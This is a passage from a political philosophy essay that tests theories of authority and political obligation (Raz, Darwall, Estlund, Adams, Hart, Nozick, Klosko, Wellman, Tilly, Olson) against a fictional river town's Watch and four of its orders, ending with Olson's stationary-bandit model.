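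The figures depend on her errors being independent of the Watch's. If she learns about raiders only from the Watch's bulletins, she may be wrong every time it is wrong, and 20 other times. They would then disagree only in those 20 cases, and the Watch would be right in all of them, so she could never catch a mistake. The count also treats all errors as equal, although she would lose only an evening by staying in for nothing and might be killed if she went out among raiders. Her 5 catches in 100 also depend on her staying in practice at judging the danger, and people who always defer may not.

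### Raz and the four orders

The curfew passes Raz's tests for most residents. They want to avoid raiders and not to draw them to their neighbours' doors, the Watch judges the danger better than they do, and few people's autonomy depends on going out on one particular night. The case is different for the resident who can see from her attic that the raiders have gone back upriver, because on this occasion she knows more than the Watch. She may still have to stay in if patrols will take anyone outdoors for a raider, because the curfew then also protects her from being mistaken for one, whatever she has seen.

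The wall levy works mainly by coordinating households. Each has some reason to help pay for the town's defence, but one household's money isn't enough to build a wall. A mason who knows more about walls than the Watch could reject its opinion on how thick to build them and still have a duty to pay. If the captain meant to spend the money on his own house, however, the order would violate the dependence thesis, and obeying it wouldn't help residents act on their own reasons.

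Whether the Watch has authority to ban other guards depends on facts about the town. If rival patrols have been shooting at each other in the dark, residents may all be safer with one company. But the ban would make a household on the edge of town less safe if the Watch's patrols never reach it, so the ban might bind a family in the market square and not that household. The Watch also stands to gain from the ban, which makes its judgement less reliable here than it is about raiders.

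The gag is the least likely to be justified on Raz's account. The Watch may know better than an editor which facts would help the raiders, and could have authority over whether she prints them. But it has no similar advantage in judging its own performance, on which it is the most biased party in town. The gag probably also fails the independence condition, since people have strong reason to form and express opinions of their rulers for themselves.

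### Good advice and the right to give orders

The American moral philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that Raz has shown only when it is wise to follow someone, not when she has a right to obedience. In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), he calls Raz's considerations reasons of the wrong kind. If someone pays you to admire a bad poem, you have a reason to try, but the money doesn't make the poem any better. The benefits of treating someone as an authority don't make her one either. For Darwall, authority involves accountability. If a man is standing on your foot, you can demand that he move, and he is answerable to you if he refuses.

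In his best-known counterexample, a man would save more sensibly for his pension if he simply did what a financial expert told him. The case seems to pass the normal justification test, yet the expert can't demand that he obey. If he ignores her instructions and spends the money on a boat, he has been foolish but hasn't wronged her.

Raz (2010), in *On Respect, Authority & Neutrality*, agreed that the expert has no authority but denied that the case meets the test. Once she has named the best fund, the client can believe her, and then he knows as well as she does which fund to choose. McBride (2011), in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, finds two principles behind this reply. The first is that an instruction doesn't meet the test if it leaves the two people knowing equally much about the matter. The second is that the client has to be able to know that the expert knows better.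 An instruction still has authority when it does more than pass on a view, as when it fixes a boundary that was vague before or coordinates drivers by choosing a side of the road when neither side was already the correct one.

This reply deals with the pension case but has awkward consequences for a protector. When the Watch reports that raiders are near, it passes on expert knowledge, and a resident who believes it can decide for her own reasons to stay at home. The Watch is right 90 times in 100, which gives her an excellent reason to believe what it says about raiders but, on Raz's reply, doesn't yet give her a duty to obey. That duty has to come from something else the curfew does, such as clearing the streets so that patrols know whom to stop.

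Raz did not accept Darwall's point about accountability. He didn't see the two theories as rivals and thought his own might be incomplete, but he doubted that adding Darwall's account would improve it. A defender of Raz could also say that a resident who breaks a useful curfew is answerable to her neighbours, but that this doesn't make her answerable to the Watch.

In a related objection, the legal philosopher Kenneth Himma argues in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right* that the normal justification thesis fails both as a principle telling an individual whom to accept as an authority and as a test of whether a state is morally legitimate. The two are easy to confuse. A resident might be wise to treat the Watch's orders as binding even if the Watch had no right to enforce them, just as a bad swimmer might be wise to obey the strongest swimmer on the beach. Raz can reply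 that his theory doesn't give clever people a general right to issue orders. A clever neighbour can usually explain her reasons, after which nobody needs her orders, and the independence condition rules out her authority over matters that people ought to settle for themselves. This reply answers the worry about the neighbour but works less well for a state, because it doesn't show why the state may force people to do what would be good for them.

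David Estlund called the underlying mistake the expert/boss fallacy. In *Democratic Authority* (2008) he grants that some people may know better than others what a society should do, but denies that this entitles them to rule it. Their fellow citizens can admit that they are right and still ask who put them in charge. Raz doesn't quite commit this fallacy, since he never infers authority from knowledge alone. He also requires that a person do better by treating the orders as binding, that getting the matter right be more important than choosing for herself, and that the orders come from a source she can recognise. But these conditions still concern how well things go if she obeys, while Estlund's question was what gives anyone the standing to command her.

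Estlund doesn't think consent is the only answer to it. In one of his cases, a plane has crashed, and a flight attendant orders an unhurt passenger to help the injured. The passenger must obey even if he refuses to accept her authority, because that refusal would be wrong. The attendant knows what to do, but his obligation to obey her comes mainly from his duty to help the injured.

Adams develops this thought into a rival theory with four conditions. Someone can have authority over you only if:

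- you already have a duty weighty enough to override your right to run your own life
- you are more likely to fulfil that duty by following her commands than by following your own judgement
- she understands and accepts the responsibility of commanding you
- she is trustworthy enough, considering how vulnerable obeying her makes you.

The condition about following her commands is Raz's normal justification thesis, limited to duties. Adams thinks the limit is necessary because people have reasons about everything, so Raz's theory could put them under the authority of cooking instructors, personal trainers and reliable computers. Raz's independence condition concerns only whether it is better to decide for oneself, and Adams replies that people have a right to decide many things that they would be better off leaving to others. For example, an interior designer needs your permission to enter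 your house even if letting her in is a good idea.

The conditions about responsibility and trust concern the commander, whom Raz largely ignores. In Adams's example, you and a doctor find badly injured hikers far from help. You have a duty to help them and she knows how, so you must do as she says. If she is mainly interested in using the hikers for research, she loses this authority, although you may still learn from what she tells you. Raz could explain the loss too, since a doctor with the wrong aims will probably give worse instructions. He would have more trouble with a commander who gives excellent orders but refuses to answer for them. Adams says such a commander has no authority, even where people ought to do what she orders for other reasons. For example, people might have to follow an irresponsible government's rules on storing chemicals simply because those rules are a good guide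 to safety.

Adams's account fits the Watch better than Raz's does. It explains why the curfew, which protects the family next door, has a stronger claim to obedience than an order to eat more vegetables, even if the Watch is just as reliable about vegetables. It also makes authority depend on whether the Watch will answer for its orders. Adams thinks an institution can show that it will through its design, for example by giving public reasons and submitting to a court.

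### Deciding together

Hershovitz argues that the normal justification thesis can't explain why people care how a government reaches its decisions. They care much less how a guitar teacher came to know which exercises to set, so long as the exercises work. A government that shut most of its citizens out of politics might still make good laws, which they would do better to follow than their own judgement. Yet those citizens could reasonably call the government illegitimate, because it treats them as people to manage rather than as equals. A fair vote can also produce a mediocre law that people ought to obey because they made it together. Hershovitz adds that a fair procedure would lose its claim to obedience if it kept producing disasters.

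Raz agreed that taking part in politics is valuable in itself and may make up for some shortfall in the quality of decisions, but he still thought that democracy's legitimacy depends on deciding well. Hershovitz would tolerate a larger shortfall.

A defender of Raz might say that his theory already covers fair procedures. If the residents have a reason to respect the result of a town vote, they conform to that reason by obeying the result. Hershovitz rejects this defence because it would make the thesis compatible with any theory of legitimacy that turned out to be true, and so empty. He adds that the test of a rule about medicines is whether it helps people make better choices about medicines, not whether they chose the rule in the proper way. He may go too far in excluding reasons about procedure, since Raz's wording covers whatever reasons apply to people. But the defence loses most of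 the thesis's usefulness, because people would first have to establish how much a fair vote matters without relying on the thesis.

Suppose the town meeting votes for a curfew that starts at nine, but the Watch, which knows more about raiders, orders everyone in by eight, making people slightly safer. Raz's theory favours the Watch unless the residents should set the hours for themselves. For Hershovitz, having decided together can matter more than the slight gain in safety.

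### Can people know who has authority?

In the 2006 article Raz defends authority as one way for people to use their own reason. A person who follows a good authority still relies on her own judgement, because she uses it to recognise that authority. Kirby thinks this commits Raz to requiring that subjects reliably believe the authority is legitimate. But Raz also held that a government may act on a true view of the good life even if many citizens reject it. He wrote that we have governments partly because of Nazis and religious extremists, who are "the people we need a government to control". They may never believe that the government has authority over them. Kirby concludes that Raz must choose between authority that respects each person's own judgement and authority that extends to people who sincerely reject it.

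Raz sometimes responds to this problem by suggesting that people of normal capacities could in principle understand why the government is legitimate. Kirby tests this suggestion with two American philosophers, the libertarian Robert Nozick and the liberal John Rawls. Suppose Nozick was right about politics, and Rawls examined Nozick's arguments carefully but remained unconvinced. Rawls might have come to know the truth if he had started from different beliefs, but Kirby points out that his dog could also have known it if it had been a libertarian philosopher.

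This problem is less serious for a protector than for a government that promotes a way of life. Residents of any religion can count burned barns and compare the Watch's warnings with what happened afterwards. Deep disagreement arises when an order trades safety against something else. For example, a resident might accept everything the Watch says about raiders and still think a free newspaper is worth having a few more raiders.

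Placani doubts that people can satisfy the knowability condition even without such disagreement, for three reasons. First, the normal justification thesis may show a resident that she should act as if the Watch were legitimate without giving her grounds to believe that it is, much as a walker may follow a map she only assumes to be accurate. Second, Raz's independence condition requires her to rank the value of getting a decision right against the value of making it herself, which she may be unable to do. Third, what reason requires of her may be too vague for her to tell whether obeying brings her closer to it.

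How much these difficulties matter depends on the order. A resident who has lived through many alarms has grounds for trusting the Watch about raiders, just as a walker who has followed a map through twenty valleys has grounds for trusting the map. She can see that one evening indoors is a small sacrifice without ranking safety against independence in general. But she might well be unable to decide whether the curfew binds her on the night her father is dying across town. Raz could accept that the Watch has no authority over her in such cases, since people who can't tell whether an authority is legitimate don't gain the benefit that was supposed to justify it.

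### What a good record establishes

On Raz's theory, a protector that claims authority has to show that its directives help people, and the protection it provides by fighting doesn't show this. Suppose the Watch stops every raid at the ford, so that nothing the residents do makes them more or less safe. They gain nothing by staying indoors, so the Watch has no authority to impose a curfew, even though it protects them perfectly. A much weaker company that could do little except tell people when to hide might have a better claim to obedience.

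A long record of accurate warnings gives residents good reason to believe the Watch about raiders. That record can help establish a duty to obey when safety also depends on residents acting together, or acting too fast for anyone to check the warning first. The duty covers orders about the danger and binds residents who wouldn't do better on their own. It can shrink if the Watch gets worse or the residents get better, and it doesn't grow with the number of raids the Watch has stopped.

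The residents also need to be able to see the Watch's record. They learn about false alarms and missed raids partly from published complaints, which the gag forbids. After a few years of the gag, the Watch might still be right 90 times in 100, but the residents would have no good way of knowing, and under the knowability condition the Watch could lose its authority over the curfew as well.

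## Fairness, gratitude and rescue as reasons to obey a protector

If a resident of the river town has promised the Watch nothing and judges danger as well as its captain does, she owes it very little on Hobbes's and Raz's accounts. But she had a quiet autumn because other people stood guard, and many philosophers think she owes something for that. Some base this obligation on fairness or gratitude, and others on her neighbors' needs.

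### Doing one's share

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed the argument from fairness in 1955. When people run a joint enterprise under rules that restrict their liberty, he wrote, those who keep the rules have a right that others who benefit should keep them too. John Rawls developed this into a general principle that nobody should gain from other people's cooperative work without doing a fair share of it. Suppose ninety households take turns on a night patrol, and another household benefits from the patrol but never takes a turn. The ninety have a complaint against that household as a free rider, but the captain who draws up the rota can complain only on their behalf.

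Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, attacked this principle with a story about a public address system. Your neighbours find one and post a list that gives each adult one day a year to play records, read the news and tell funny stories. You have sometimes opened your window to listen. When your turn comes after 138 days, Nozick thinks you don't have to take it. You may have enjoyed the broadcasts and still think a year of them isn't worth a day of your time. Even if it is, your neighbours may benefit much more than you do, or you may be refusing because you want them to consider a better scheme. In a blunter example, someone throws a book into your house and then demands payment.

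Nozick also denies that people may always enforce the duties others owe them. Suppose you promise to help me move house, but only after I have promised not to force you. You now owe me your help, but I have no right to compel it. So even if fairness required your day at the microphone, your neighbours would need a further argument to justify forcing you.

The book example closely resembles the case of the Watch, which came uninvited and did the fighting itself. Hart's wording might cover the Watch's own men, since they follow its rules and the town benefits, but then any disciplined band could place people under an obligation by doing them a favour. The principle is more plausible when the residents share the work as well as the benefit, for instance by building a wall together.

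Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, distinguishes accepting a benefit from merely receiving it. If four families dig a well and a fifth draws water from it, the fifth has accepted a benefit and ought to help with the digging. Safe streets are different, because people get them whether they want them or not. Simmons thinks someone can accept such a benefit only if she takes it willingly and knows it comes from other people's cooperation. In his view, most citizens have only received the benefits of government, so fairness doesn't require them to obey.

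Simmons's account makes a person's duty depend on what she believes, and people can believe what suits them. A resident might persuade herself that the raiders would never have attacked her street. The philosopher Massimo Renzo argues that the account is incomplete because some people fail to meet its conditions only through self-deception. Renzo is probably right, although a protector that wants to be paid will readily blame any refusal on self-deception.

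### Goods that nobody can do without

Klosko (1987), in *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, replies that Nozick's examples work only because they involve goods of little value. He imagines a small territory whose neighbours have announced that they will massacre everyone in it. The inhabitants introduce compulsory military service, followed by years of reserve duty. One man would rather go about his business, and enough others serve to keep him safe whether he joins them or not. He never asked for the scheme, but Klosko thinks he obviously has to do his part.

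Klosko calls goods like defence presumptive, because we can presume that people want them whatever else they want. A scheme that supplies one can bind people who never agreed to it, provided that:

- the good is worth what it costs the community to provide
- the good is indispensable to an acceptable life
- the scheme shares out its benefits and burdens fairly.

In a later article, *Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits*, Klosko gives physical security as the most notable case of a benefit that can oblige people who haven't accepted it. But even defence can fail the condition that a benefit be worth the burden of providing it. In 1836 a powerful Mexican army surrounded the Alamo, a fort in Texas, and the defenders fought to the death. Klosko thinks they couldn't have obliged an unwilling man to stay, because they had almost no chance of success. A protector therefore can't require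 people to support a hopeless defence, however much they want to be safe.

The military example is persuasive, but perhaps not because of fairness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that Klosko has moved the emphasis from enjoying a benefit to the importance of what the scheme provides, so that the duty to serve may rest on a natural duty to help one's compatriots. Suppose a woman in the threatened territory owns a fast boat and could leave on the morning of the attack. She gains little from the army, yet it would be strange if her neighbours had no claim on her help. Klosko thinks the duty comes from fairness because it depends on what other people do, and the reluctant man would have no duty to serve if nobody else did. But a duty to rescue people can also depend on others when no one can carry out the rescue alone.

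Klosko also uses protection to justify other demands. He thinks a government that already provides defence may make people pay for roads and parks too, unless the whole package then stops benefiting a person or becomes unfair. A government that offered only roads and parks could not demand payment for them, however many it offered. Suppose protection is worth 100 coins a year to a household and costs it 40. The Watch adds a parade ground, which is worth 5 coins to the household and costs it 30. The household now gets benefits worth 105 coins for 70, so the package still leaves it better off, although the parade ground costs it 25 coins more than it is worth. The fairness condition would rule this out if only the Watch's officers enjoyed the parade ground. But if everyone got the same poor bargain, it is hard to see what would be unfair about it. The more valuable the protection, the more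 a protector could add to the bill, which seems a bad result. Klosko judges the package as a whole because people can seldom separate the costs of its parts. Where the accounts do separate them, it would be better to judge each addition by itself.

Fairness supports the wall levy better than any other order. If the wall needs ninety of the town's hundred households to pay, each household might prefer to be one of the ten that don't, but the wall won't be built if too many refuse. Fairness can also require limited obedience, because somebody has to set the shares. Klosko, in *Fixed Content of Political Obligations*, connects this with authority, since a theory of political obligation has to explain how each person's exact duties are settled. A resident who thinks the levy should be nine coins still owes ten if the town has fairly set it at ten. She owes it to the other households, so the captain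 can't excuse his friends from paying.

The curfew fits the principle if it works only when most people stay in. The guard ban doesn't fit, because a household that pays its full levy and also hires its own guard isn't taking advantage of anyone. The gag doesn't fit either, because keeping quiet about the levy doesn't contribute to the town's defence. The other households can answer the resident who prefers the company across the river by pointing out that she benefits from the wall they are paying for. That gives the Watch some claim to her money as long as the others keep paying, but none if they all change companies.

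### What a grateful resident owes

The argument from gratitude goes back to the *Crito*, where Socrates counts what Athens has given him among his reasons for staying in prison. He imagines the laws comparing themselves to his parents and claiming even more respect than parents deserve. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he also argues that he has agreed to live under the city's laws, and that escaping would mistreat his fellow citizens and weaken the courts. Blackstone later described allegiance to the king as a debt of gratitude.

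Comparing a city to a parent does less to justify obedience than it seems to. A grown woman may owe her parents a great deal, including care when they are old, but she doesn't have to let them choose her job. People usually show gratitude through thanks, goodwill and a readiness to help when the benefactor needs it, and they decide for themselves what form the help should take. A neighbour who pulls your child out of a river doesn't gain the right to tell you how to vote. Klosko also objects that gratitude usually leaves the choice of act open, while a political obligation requires a particular one.

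The philosopher A. D. M. Walker tried to close this gap in 1988, in *Political Obligation and the Argument from Gratitude*. He dropped the idea that obedience repays the state and argued roughly as follows:

1. People who have benefited from someone owe it to that benefactor not to act against its interests.
2. Citizens have benefited from their state.
3. Breaking the law is against the state's interests.
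4. Citizens therefore have a duty of gratitude to obey the law.

In an essay for Libertarianism.org, Aaron Ross Powell agrees that obedience is no longer an odd form of repayment in this version. But he thinks the resulting duty is weak, since Walker accepts that justice can outweigh gratitude.

The argument also has earlier problems. A resident who crosses an empty street during the curfew, on a night when the raiders have gone home, does the Watch no harm. The Watch might suffer if everyone did the same, but that is a complaint about unfairness rather than ingratitude. The duty not to act against a benefactor's interests is also too broad. If the surgeon who saved your life runs for mayor, you may vote for her opponent, although you shouldn't spread lies about her. Walker's argument probably misunderstands gratitude, since it might support the gag even better than the curfew. A newspaper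 can hurt the Watch far more than one person out for a walk can.

What people owe also depends on why their benefactor acted. Simmons holds that a benefactor must make a special effort or sacrifice to earn gratitude, and that help given by accident or for the wrong reasons doesn't count. Residents would owe little thanks to a company that drove off the raiders only to collect the taxes itself. Gratitude doesn't solve the particularity problem either, because, as Powell points out, people can owe it to more than one benefactor. If two companies had beaten the raiders together, the residents would owe thanks to both, but could hardly obey both when their orders conflicted.

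The blog post *The Gratitude Theory of Political Obligation* (2025) argues that critics rely on implausible accounts of gratitude, and adds that no theory built on a single factor can be complete. Gratitude explains something that the other theories miss. A town that let its wounded guards beg would be behaving badly, even if it had paid every levy. The residents owe those men care and perhaps a pension, and should hesitate before turning the company out of its barracks, but they could do all this without obeying any of the four orders.

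### Other people in danger

Christopher Heath Wellman, in *Is There a Duty to Obey the Law?*, written with Simmons, doubts that a state can justify coercing people by the benefit to them. Some people may not be better off, such as a rugged individualist who would rather take her chances without a government. Wellman relies instead on the benefit to others. In his example, Alice may take Carolyn's car without permission because that is the only way to get Beth to a hospital and save her life. Wellman argues that a state may likewise coerce people when this is the only way to rescue everyone in its territory from the dangers of life without government, as long as it places no unreasonable burden on those it coerces.

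Klosko discusses another of Wellman's examples in *Samaritanism and Political Obligation*. Alice, Beth and Carolyn each own part of a bus that a group of people needs in order to escape danger. A mechanic may take the parts and assemble the bus because, Wellman says, "the peril of others generates weightier moral reasons" than each owner's claim to run her own affairs. But the bus won't run without Carolyn's part, while a town of a hundred households is about as safe if one of them doesn't pay. Wellman therefore has to appeal to fairness as well. He treats the rescue as a shared job and holds that each person must do her part.

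These cases show more about permission to coerce than about obedience. Carolyn ought to let the car go because Beth needs it, but, as in Huemer's lifeboat, the emergency gives Alice no right to rule Carolyn afterwards. There is also a limit to the sacrifices a duty of rescue can require. It is reasonable to ask people to pay a modest levy to save their neighbours, but a protector sometimes has to ask them to risk their lives, and it is much less clear that the duty goes that far.

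Rawls eventually decided that fair play binds only people who have voluntarily accepted benefits or used the opportunities a scheme offers, which leaves out most citizens. He based their duty to obey on a natural duty of justice, which requires everyone to support and comply with just institutions that exist and apply to them, whatever they have promised or received. Because this duty covers only just institutions, the Watch could not invoke it merely by keeping raiders out. It would also need fair courts and some way for residents to hold it to account, and the gag would count against it.

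Klosko's *Duties to assist others and political obligations* discusses theories that base obedience on duties to people in need. They all have difficulty with particularity, that is, with explaining why a person owes obedience to one protector in particular, since there are people in need everywhere. A resident could send her ten coins to a village downstream that has no wall, and might save more lives by doing so. Wellman can answer that nobody would be safe if everyone chose their own cause, so the town has to assign each person a share. This explains why the residents need a common scheme, but not why it must be the Watch's.

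Simmons raises a similar problem for Rawls by asking when an institution "applies" to someone. If the Watch only has to declare that the town lies in its territory, any company could acquire subjects by making the same declaration. If people must first join it or accept its benefits, their duty comes from consent or fair play. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron has offered a better answer. People who live side by side will come into conflict, so they need common rules, and an institution applies to them if it has to deal with them to settle their disputes justly. This explains why a resident must respect the town's courts and not those of an equally just city a thousand miles away. But it gives no reason to prefer one of two bodies that could serve the town equally well, except that one is already at work.

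In *Duties of Samaritanism and Political Obligation*, Renzo (2008) argues that Wellman's theory can't account for some features of the relation between states and citizens that Wellman seems to value. The samaritan duty does look oddly impersonal, since a trader passing through a town has the same reason to help people in danger there as a woman whose family has lived there for a century.

That is less of a defect if we only want to know when people should follow a protector's orders. Both of them should keep the curfew if going out would draw raiders to someone's door. The residents should also pay a reasonable levy, and give up their own guards if keeping them would lead to armed rivals fighting in the streets. In each case they have to act because of what would otherwise happen to other people, and the Watch's order matters only as far as it helps prevent that harm.

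### From rival agencies to one protector

Nozick rejected the principle of fairness, but he thought a protector could come to hold something like a state's power without wronging anyone. He begins with people who have rights but no government. They might form groups in which everybody answers a call for help, but then they would always be on call, sometimes for quarrelsome or paranoid members. So businesses start to sell protection instead.

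Sooner or later, clients of different protection agencies quarrel, and the agencies disagree about who is right. If the agencies fight and one keeps winning, the loser's clients switch to the winner. If each wins near its own headquarters, people move or change agencies until each agency controls a separate area. If they are evenly matched, they may tire of fighting and agree to accept the rulings of a common court. In every case, nearly everyone in an area ends up under one system. Other markets needn't work this way, because the second-best shoemaker still sells good shoes, whereas a guard company is worth much less once your opponent has hired a stronger one.

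A few people, whom Nozick calls independents, refuse to join and go on punishing wrongdoers themselves. The dominant agency may stop them from using unreliable or unfair methods on its clients, because anyone may resist such methods and its clients have asked it to resist for them. The independents have the same right, but only the dominant agency can enforce its own view of which methods are reliable. Nozick calls this a de facto monopoly.

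The agency then owes the independents compensation, because their methods might never have harmed anyone. Nozick compares them to a man with epilepsy whom other people forbid to drive. They gain safety by taking away a normal part of his life, so they must compensate him for the disadvantage. If taxis would cost him 100 a month and he would have spent 70 on running a car, they owe him 30. An independent who can't punish the agency's clients is also left exposed to them, and the least expensive remedy is usually for the agency to protect him. It may charge him for this protection, but must cover whatever he can't pay without hardship. The agency therefore ends up protecting nearly everyone, as a minimal state would.

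Nozick argues that the dominant protection agency has no right that other people lack, although it acts for more people than anyone else does. He compares it to a restaurant, which may bill you if you choose to eat there but has no right to your custom. Nobody is entitled to be the dominant agency. Clients owe it what they agreed to, and everyone else must not interfere when it justly defends its clients. Independents must give up dangerous methods of punishment because of the danger, whether or not the agency orders them to.

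The difficulty is that the agency judges its own methods as well as everyone else's. Nozick expects it to find other people's procedures unreliable or unfair, even when they are the same as its own. If it stops an independent whose methods are sound, it has wronged her, and protecting her from its clients doesn't make the prohibition right. Nozick does give people a right to see information showing that a procedure is reliable and fair before anyone uses it on them, and to resist until they have seen it. But resistance may achieve little against an agency that has beaten all its rivals.

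The Watch isn't yet like Nozick's agency, because nobody has hired it. If most residents hired it, it could stop a man from hanging one of its clients as a thief after a five-minute trial. It might also impose the curfew on people whose movements would endanger its clients, but it would have to compensate a midwife who lost her living by staying in. It could collect the wall levy only from households that had agreed to pay. The guard ban goes too far, since Nozick lets new agencies compete for clients and doesn't let the dominant one forbid immediate self-defence. Nothing in his account supports the gag, which could keep residents from learning whether the Watch's trials are fair.

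## Protectors who cause or exploit the danger

Suppose the captain of the river town's Watch has been paying the raiders to attack when he wants to raise the levy and to retreat when the Watch rides out. The Watch still stops every raid, and anyone who ignores the curfew may still die. But most people would think the captain had lost any claim he had on the town.

Arguments for obeying a protector usually assume that the danger already exists. Nozick's account of protective agencies, for instance, starts with clients who already have enemies. Some of these arguments can easily explain why payments to the protector matter, but others can explain this only with difficulty.

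### Who supplies the danger?

The American sociologist Charles Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, compares European states with protection rackets, in which a strongman makes merchants pay him to avoid damage that he threatens to do. Tilly calls someone a racketeer if he both creates a danger and charges for protection against it. He considers a protector legitimate if he provides protection that people need and has little control over when the danger appears, especially if he charges no more than his competitors.

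Tilly thinks many governments fail this test because they provoke or invent foreign threats, and because their own taxes and repression are often the largest danger to their citizens' livelihoods. In early modern Europe, rulers were hard to tell from bandits. Kings hired pirates and let their soldiers live by plunder, and many of these soldiers turned to banditry when a war ended. On England's northern border, the Percy and Dacre families kept private armies that threatened the Crown but also held off the Scots.

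Tilly argues that states used violence to defeat rivals abroad, defeat rivals at home, protect their clients from enemies, and collect the money for all this. The clients were mostly landlords, churchmen and the king's armed followers, so a peasant could pay for a lot of state violence but get little protection.

Tilly concedes that his essay offers "few illustrations and no evidence worthy of the name". His comparison also covers a wide range of cases. The captain who hires raiders is at one extreme. A captain who provokes raiders to attack again by burning their village has caused some of the danger, but perhaps not all of it. He can still base a claim to obedience on protection against the raids that would have happened anyway.

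Profiting from a danger is also different from causing it. A doctor does nothing wrong by earning her living from illness, but she does wrong if she withholds a cure to keep charging for visits. The condition that a protector must not cause the danger should therefore also rule out deliberately prolonging it. Even a protector that meets this condition has shown only that it offers an honest service, as a locksmith does, which is not enough to create a duty to obey.

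### What the residents still owe

The captain's payments are the hardest case for Hobbes. Residents may defend themselves while the raids go on. But if they promise to obey the captain in return for his calling off the raiders, Hobbes has to treat their promise as binding, like any other promise to a conqueror.

Raz's theory has a stranger difficulty, because the normal justification thesis seems to favour the racketeer. A captain who hires the raiders knows exactly when they will come, so his warnings could always be right, while an honest Watch's are right 90 times in 100. Residents would then do better by following his curfew than the Watch's. Raz could reply that the captain doesn't base his orders on the residents' reasons, and that obedience helps sustain a racket they have good reason to end. This reply works well against the levy but less well against one night's curfew. Adams's requirement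 that a commander be trustworthy explains more directly why the captain lacks authority.

A captain who pays the raiders threatening a town has no claim to its gratitude for protecting it, just as a woman owes no thanks to a man who pushes her into a river and then pulls her out. He also can't justify coercing people by appealing to necessity, as someone could in Huemer's lifeboat example, because he could make the town safe by no longer paying the raiders.

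Residents' duties to one another are harder to cancel. A resident should still keep the curfew for her neighbours' sake, whoever sent the raiders. Suppose the captain demands 1,000 coins from a hundred households and threatens to let the town burn unless they pay in full. If one household refuses to pay its ten coins, its neighbours have to cover them. It may therefore owe its neighbours those ten coins, even though no household owes the captain anything.

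In American law, the state can acquire duties by creating a danger. In *DeShaney*, the Supreme Court noted that the county had played no part in creating the danger Joshua faced at home. Many federal appeals courts have since held that officials can be liable when they create or increase a danger. On this approach, the captain's payments would give residents a claim against him.

The payments are also a reason to reconsider the guard ban and the gag. Tilly's test is whether a protector charges more than its competitors, and residents can't make that comparison if the Watch allows no competitors. The gag keeps the resident from publishing what she has discovered.

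### Buying protection in Sicily

Some customers of a protection business get a service they want. In *The Sicilian Mafia* (1993), the sociologist Diego Gambetta describes the mafia as an industry that sells private protection, much of it to people who want to trade but don't trust each other or the courts. A cattle breeder told him that when a butcher comes to buy an animal, each man expects the other to cheat, so they both pay a third man to guarantee the deal.

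The guarantor hasn't made the butchers or breeders dishonest, so he passes Tilly's test better than the strongman does. But his income depends on their distrust. If they learned to rely on each other, or on a good court, they would stop paying him. Gambetta argues that mafiosi therefore have an interest in keeping some distrust in the market. They can do this by letting a few people get cheated, preferably people who haven't paid. Protection can also increase demand for itself without anyone planning it, because thieves who avoid protected farms will go to unprotected ones.

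A breeder who asked for the guarantee may owe the fee because he made a deal, but the deal doesn't oblige him to vote as the guarantor tells him or to refuse to talk to the police. It also matters whether he could have said no. Many mafia customers never asked for protection and pay because they fear what will happen if they don't, so the same man can be a guarantor to one shopkeeper and an extortionist to another.

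### Olson's stationary bandit

A protector that lives on a share of everything people produce has more reason to want the danger gone. The economist Mancur Olson developed this idea in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) after reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a warlord in 1920s China. Feng taxed people heavily, but he also suppressed bandits and defeated White Wolf's roving army. Most people in his territory apparently much preferred him to the bandits.

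Roving bandits take whatever they find, since anything they leave will go to the next gang, and people soon stop producing anything worth stealing. A stationary bandit, Olson's term for a ruler like Feng, takes only part of what people produce and keeps other thieves out, so that people keep working and he can tax them again next year.

Suppose the river town would produce 100 coins' worth of goods a year without taxes, and that at tax rate *t* its output falls to 100(1 − *t*). A ruler then collects 100*t*(1 − *t*):

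| Tax rate | Output | Ruler collects | Residents keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 9 | 81 |
| 30% | 70 | 21 | 49 |
| **50%** | **50** | **25** | **25** |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A ruler who wants as much money as possible takes half of the total and collects 25. At a higher rate he would collect less, because the total would shrink faster than his share grew. He stops at half for his own sake, although residents would be much better off at 10 percent.

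The same share determines how much order the bandit provides. If spending another coin on patrols raises output by three coins, he collects half of that, 1.5, and gains half a coin. If it raises output by only 1.5, he collects 0.75 and loses a quarter of a coin. He therefore keeps spending until the last coin raises output by exactly two. Residents who paid for the patrols themselves and kept all the extra output would continue until the last coin raised it by one. So the bandit won't pay for patrols that raise output by between one and two coins for each coin spent, even though they would benefit the town.

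Under Olson's rule, a ruler spends on order until the last coin raises output by the reciprocal of his share of output. A ruler who takes a third stops when the last coin adds only three coins of output. A ruling majority spends more on order because its members earn income as well as collecting taxes. In one of Olson's examples, they earn three-fifths of the country's income and take another fifth in taxes. They get four-fifths of any gain, so they would spend until the last coin added only 1.25 coins of output.

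All this assumes that the ruler expects to stay in power. Suppose a mill is worth 100 coins and yields him 10 a year in tax. If he expects to lose power in five years, he can collect 50 by taxing the mill or get 100 by seizing it now. Olson argues that a ruler with no reason to care about the future becomes a roving bandit again. He adds that no promise by the ruler can prevent this, because an autocrat can overrule any judge who tries to enforce it.

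The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), doubts that such rulers want money above all. Stalin and Mao may have been maximising their personal power. A ruler with a whole country to lose might also keep his subjects poor and closely controlled, for fear that richer and freer people would overthrow him. Olson recognised that autocrats spend heavily on armies and prestige, but in his model they still want a productive country to pay for these. If Cowen is right, the bandit's self-interest protects people less than Olson's model implies.

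### Useful but not legitimate

Even if the arithmetic is correct, it doesn't give the bandit a right to rule. Olson writes that the warlords "had no claim to legitimacy" and that only their regular collections distinguished them from other thieves. He compares the roving bandit to a wolf and the stationary one to a rancher, who guards and waters his cattle. The cattle are safer with the rancher, but he looks after them for his own profit.

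The residents keep 25 coins under the stationary bandit and nothing under the roving ones, so they have good reason to prefer him and perhaps to help him fight the others. But he looks good only because the alternative is another bandit, and that doesn't mean they owe him what he takes. If a mugger takes half your money when another would have taken all of it, you still don't owe him the half.

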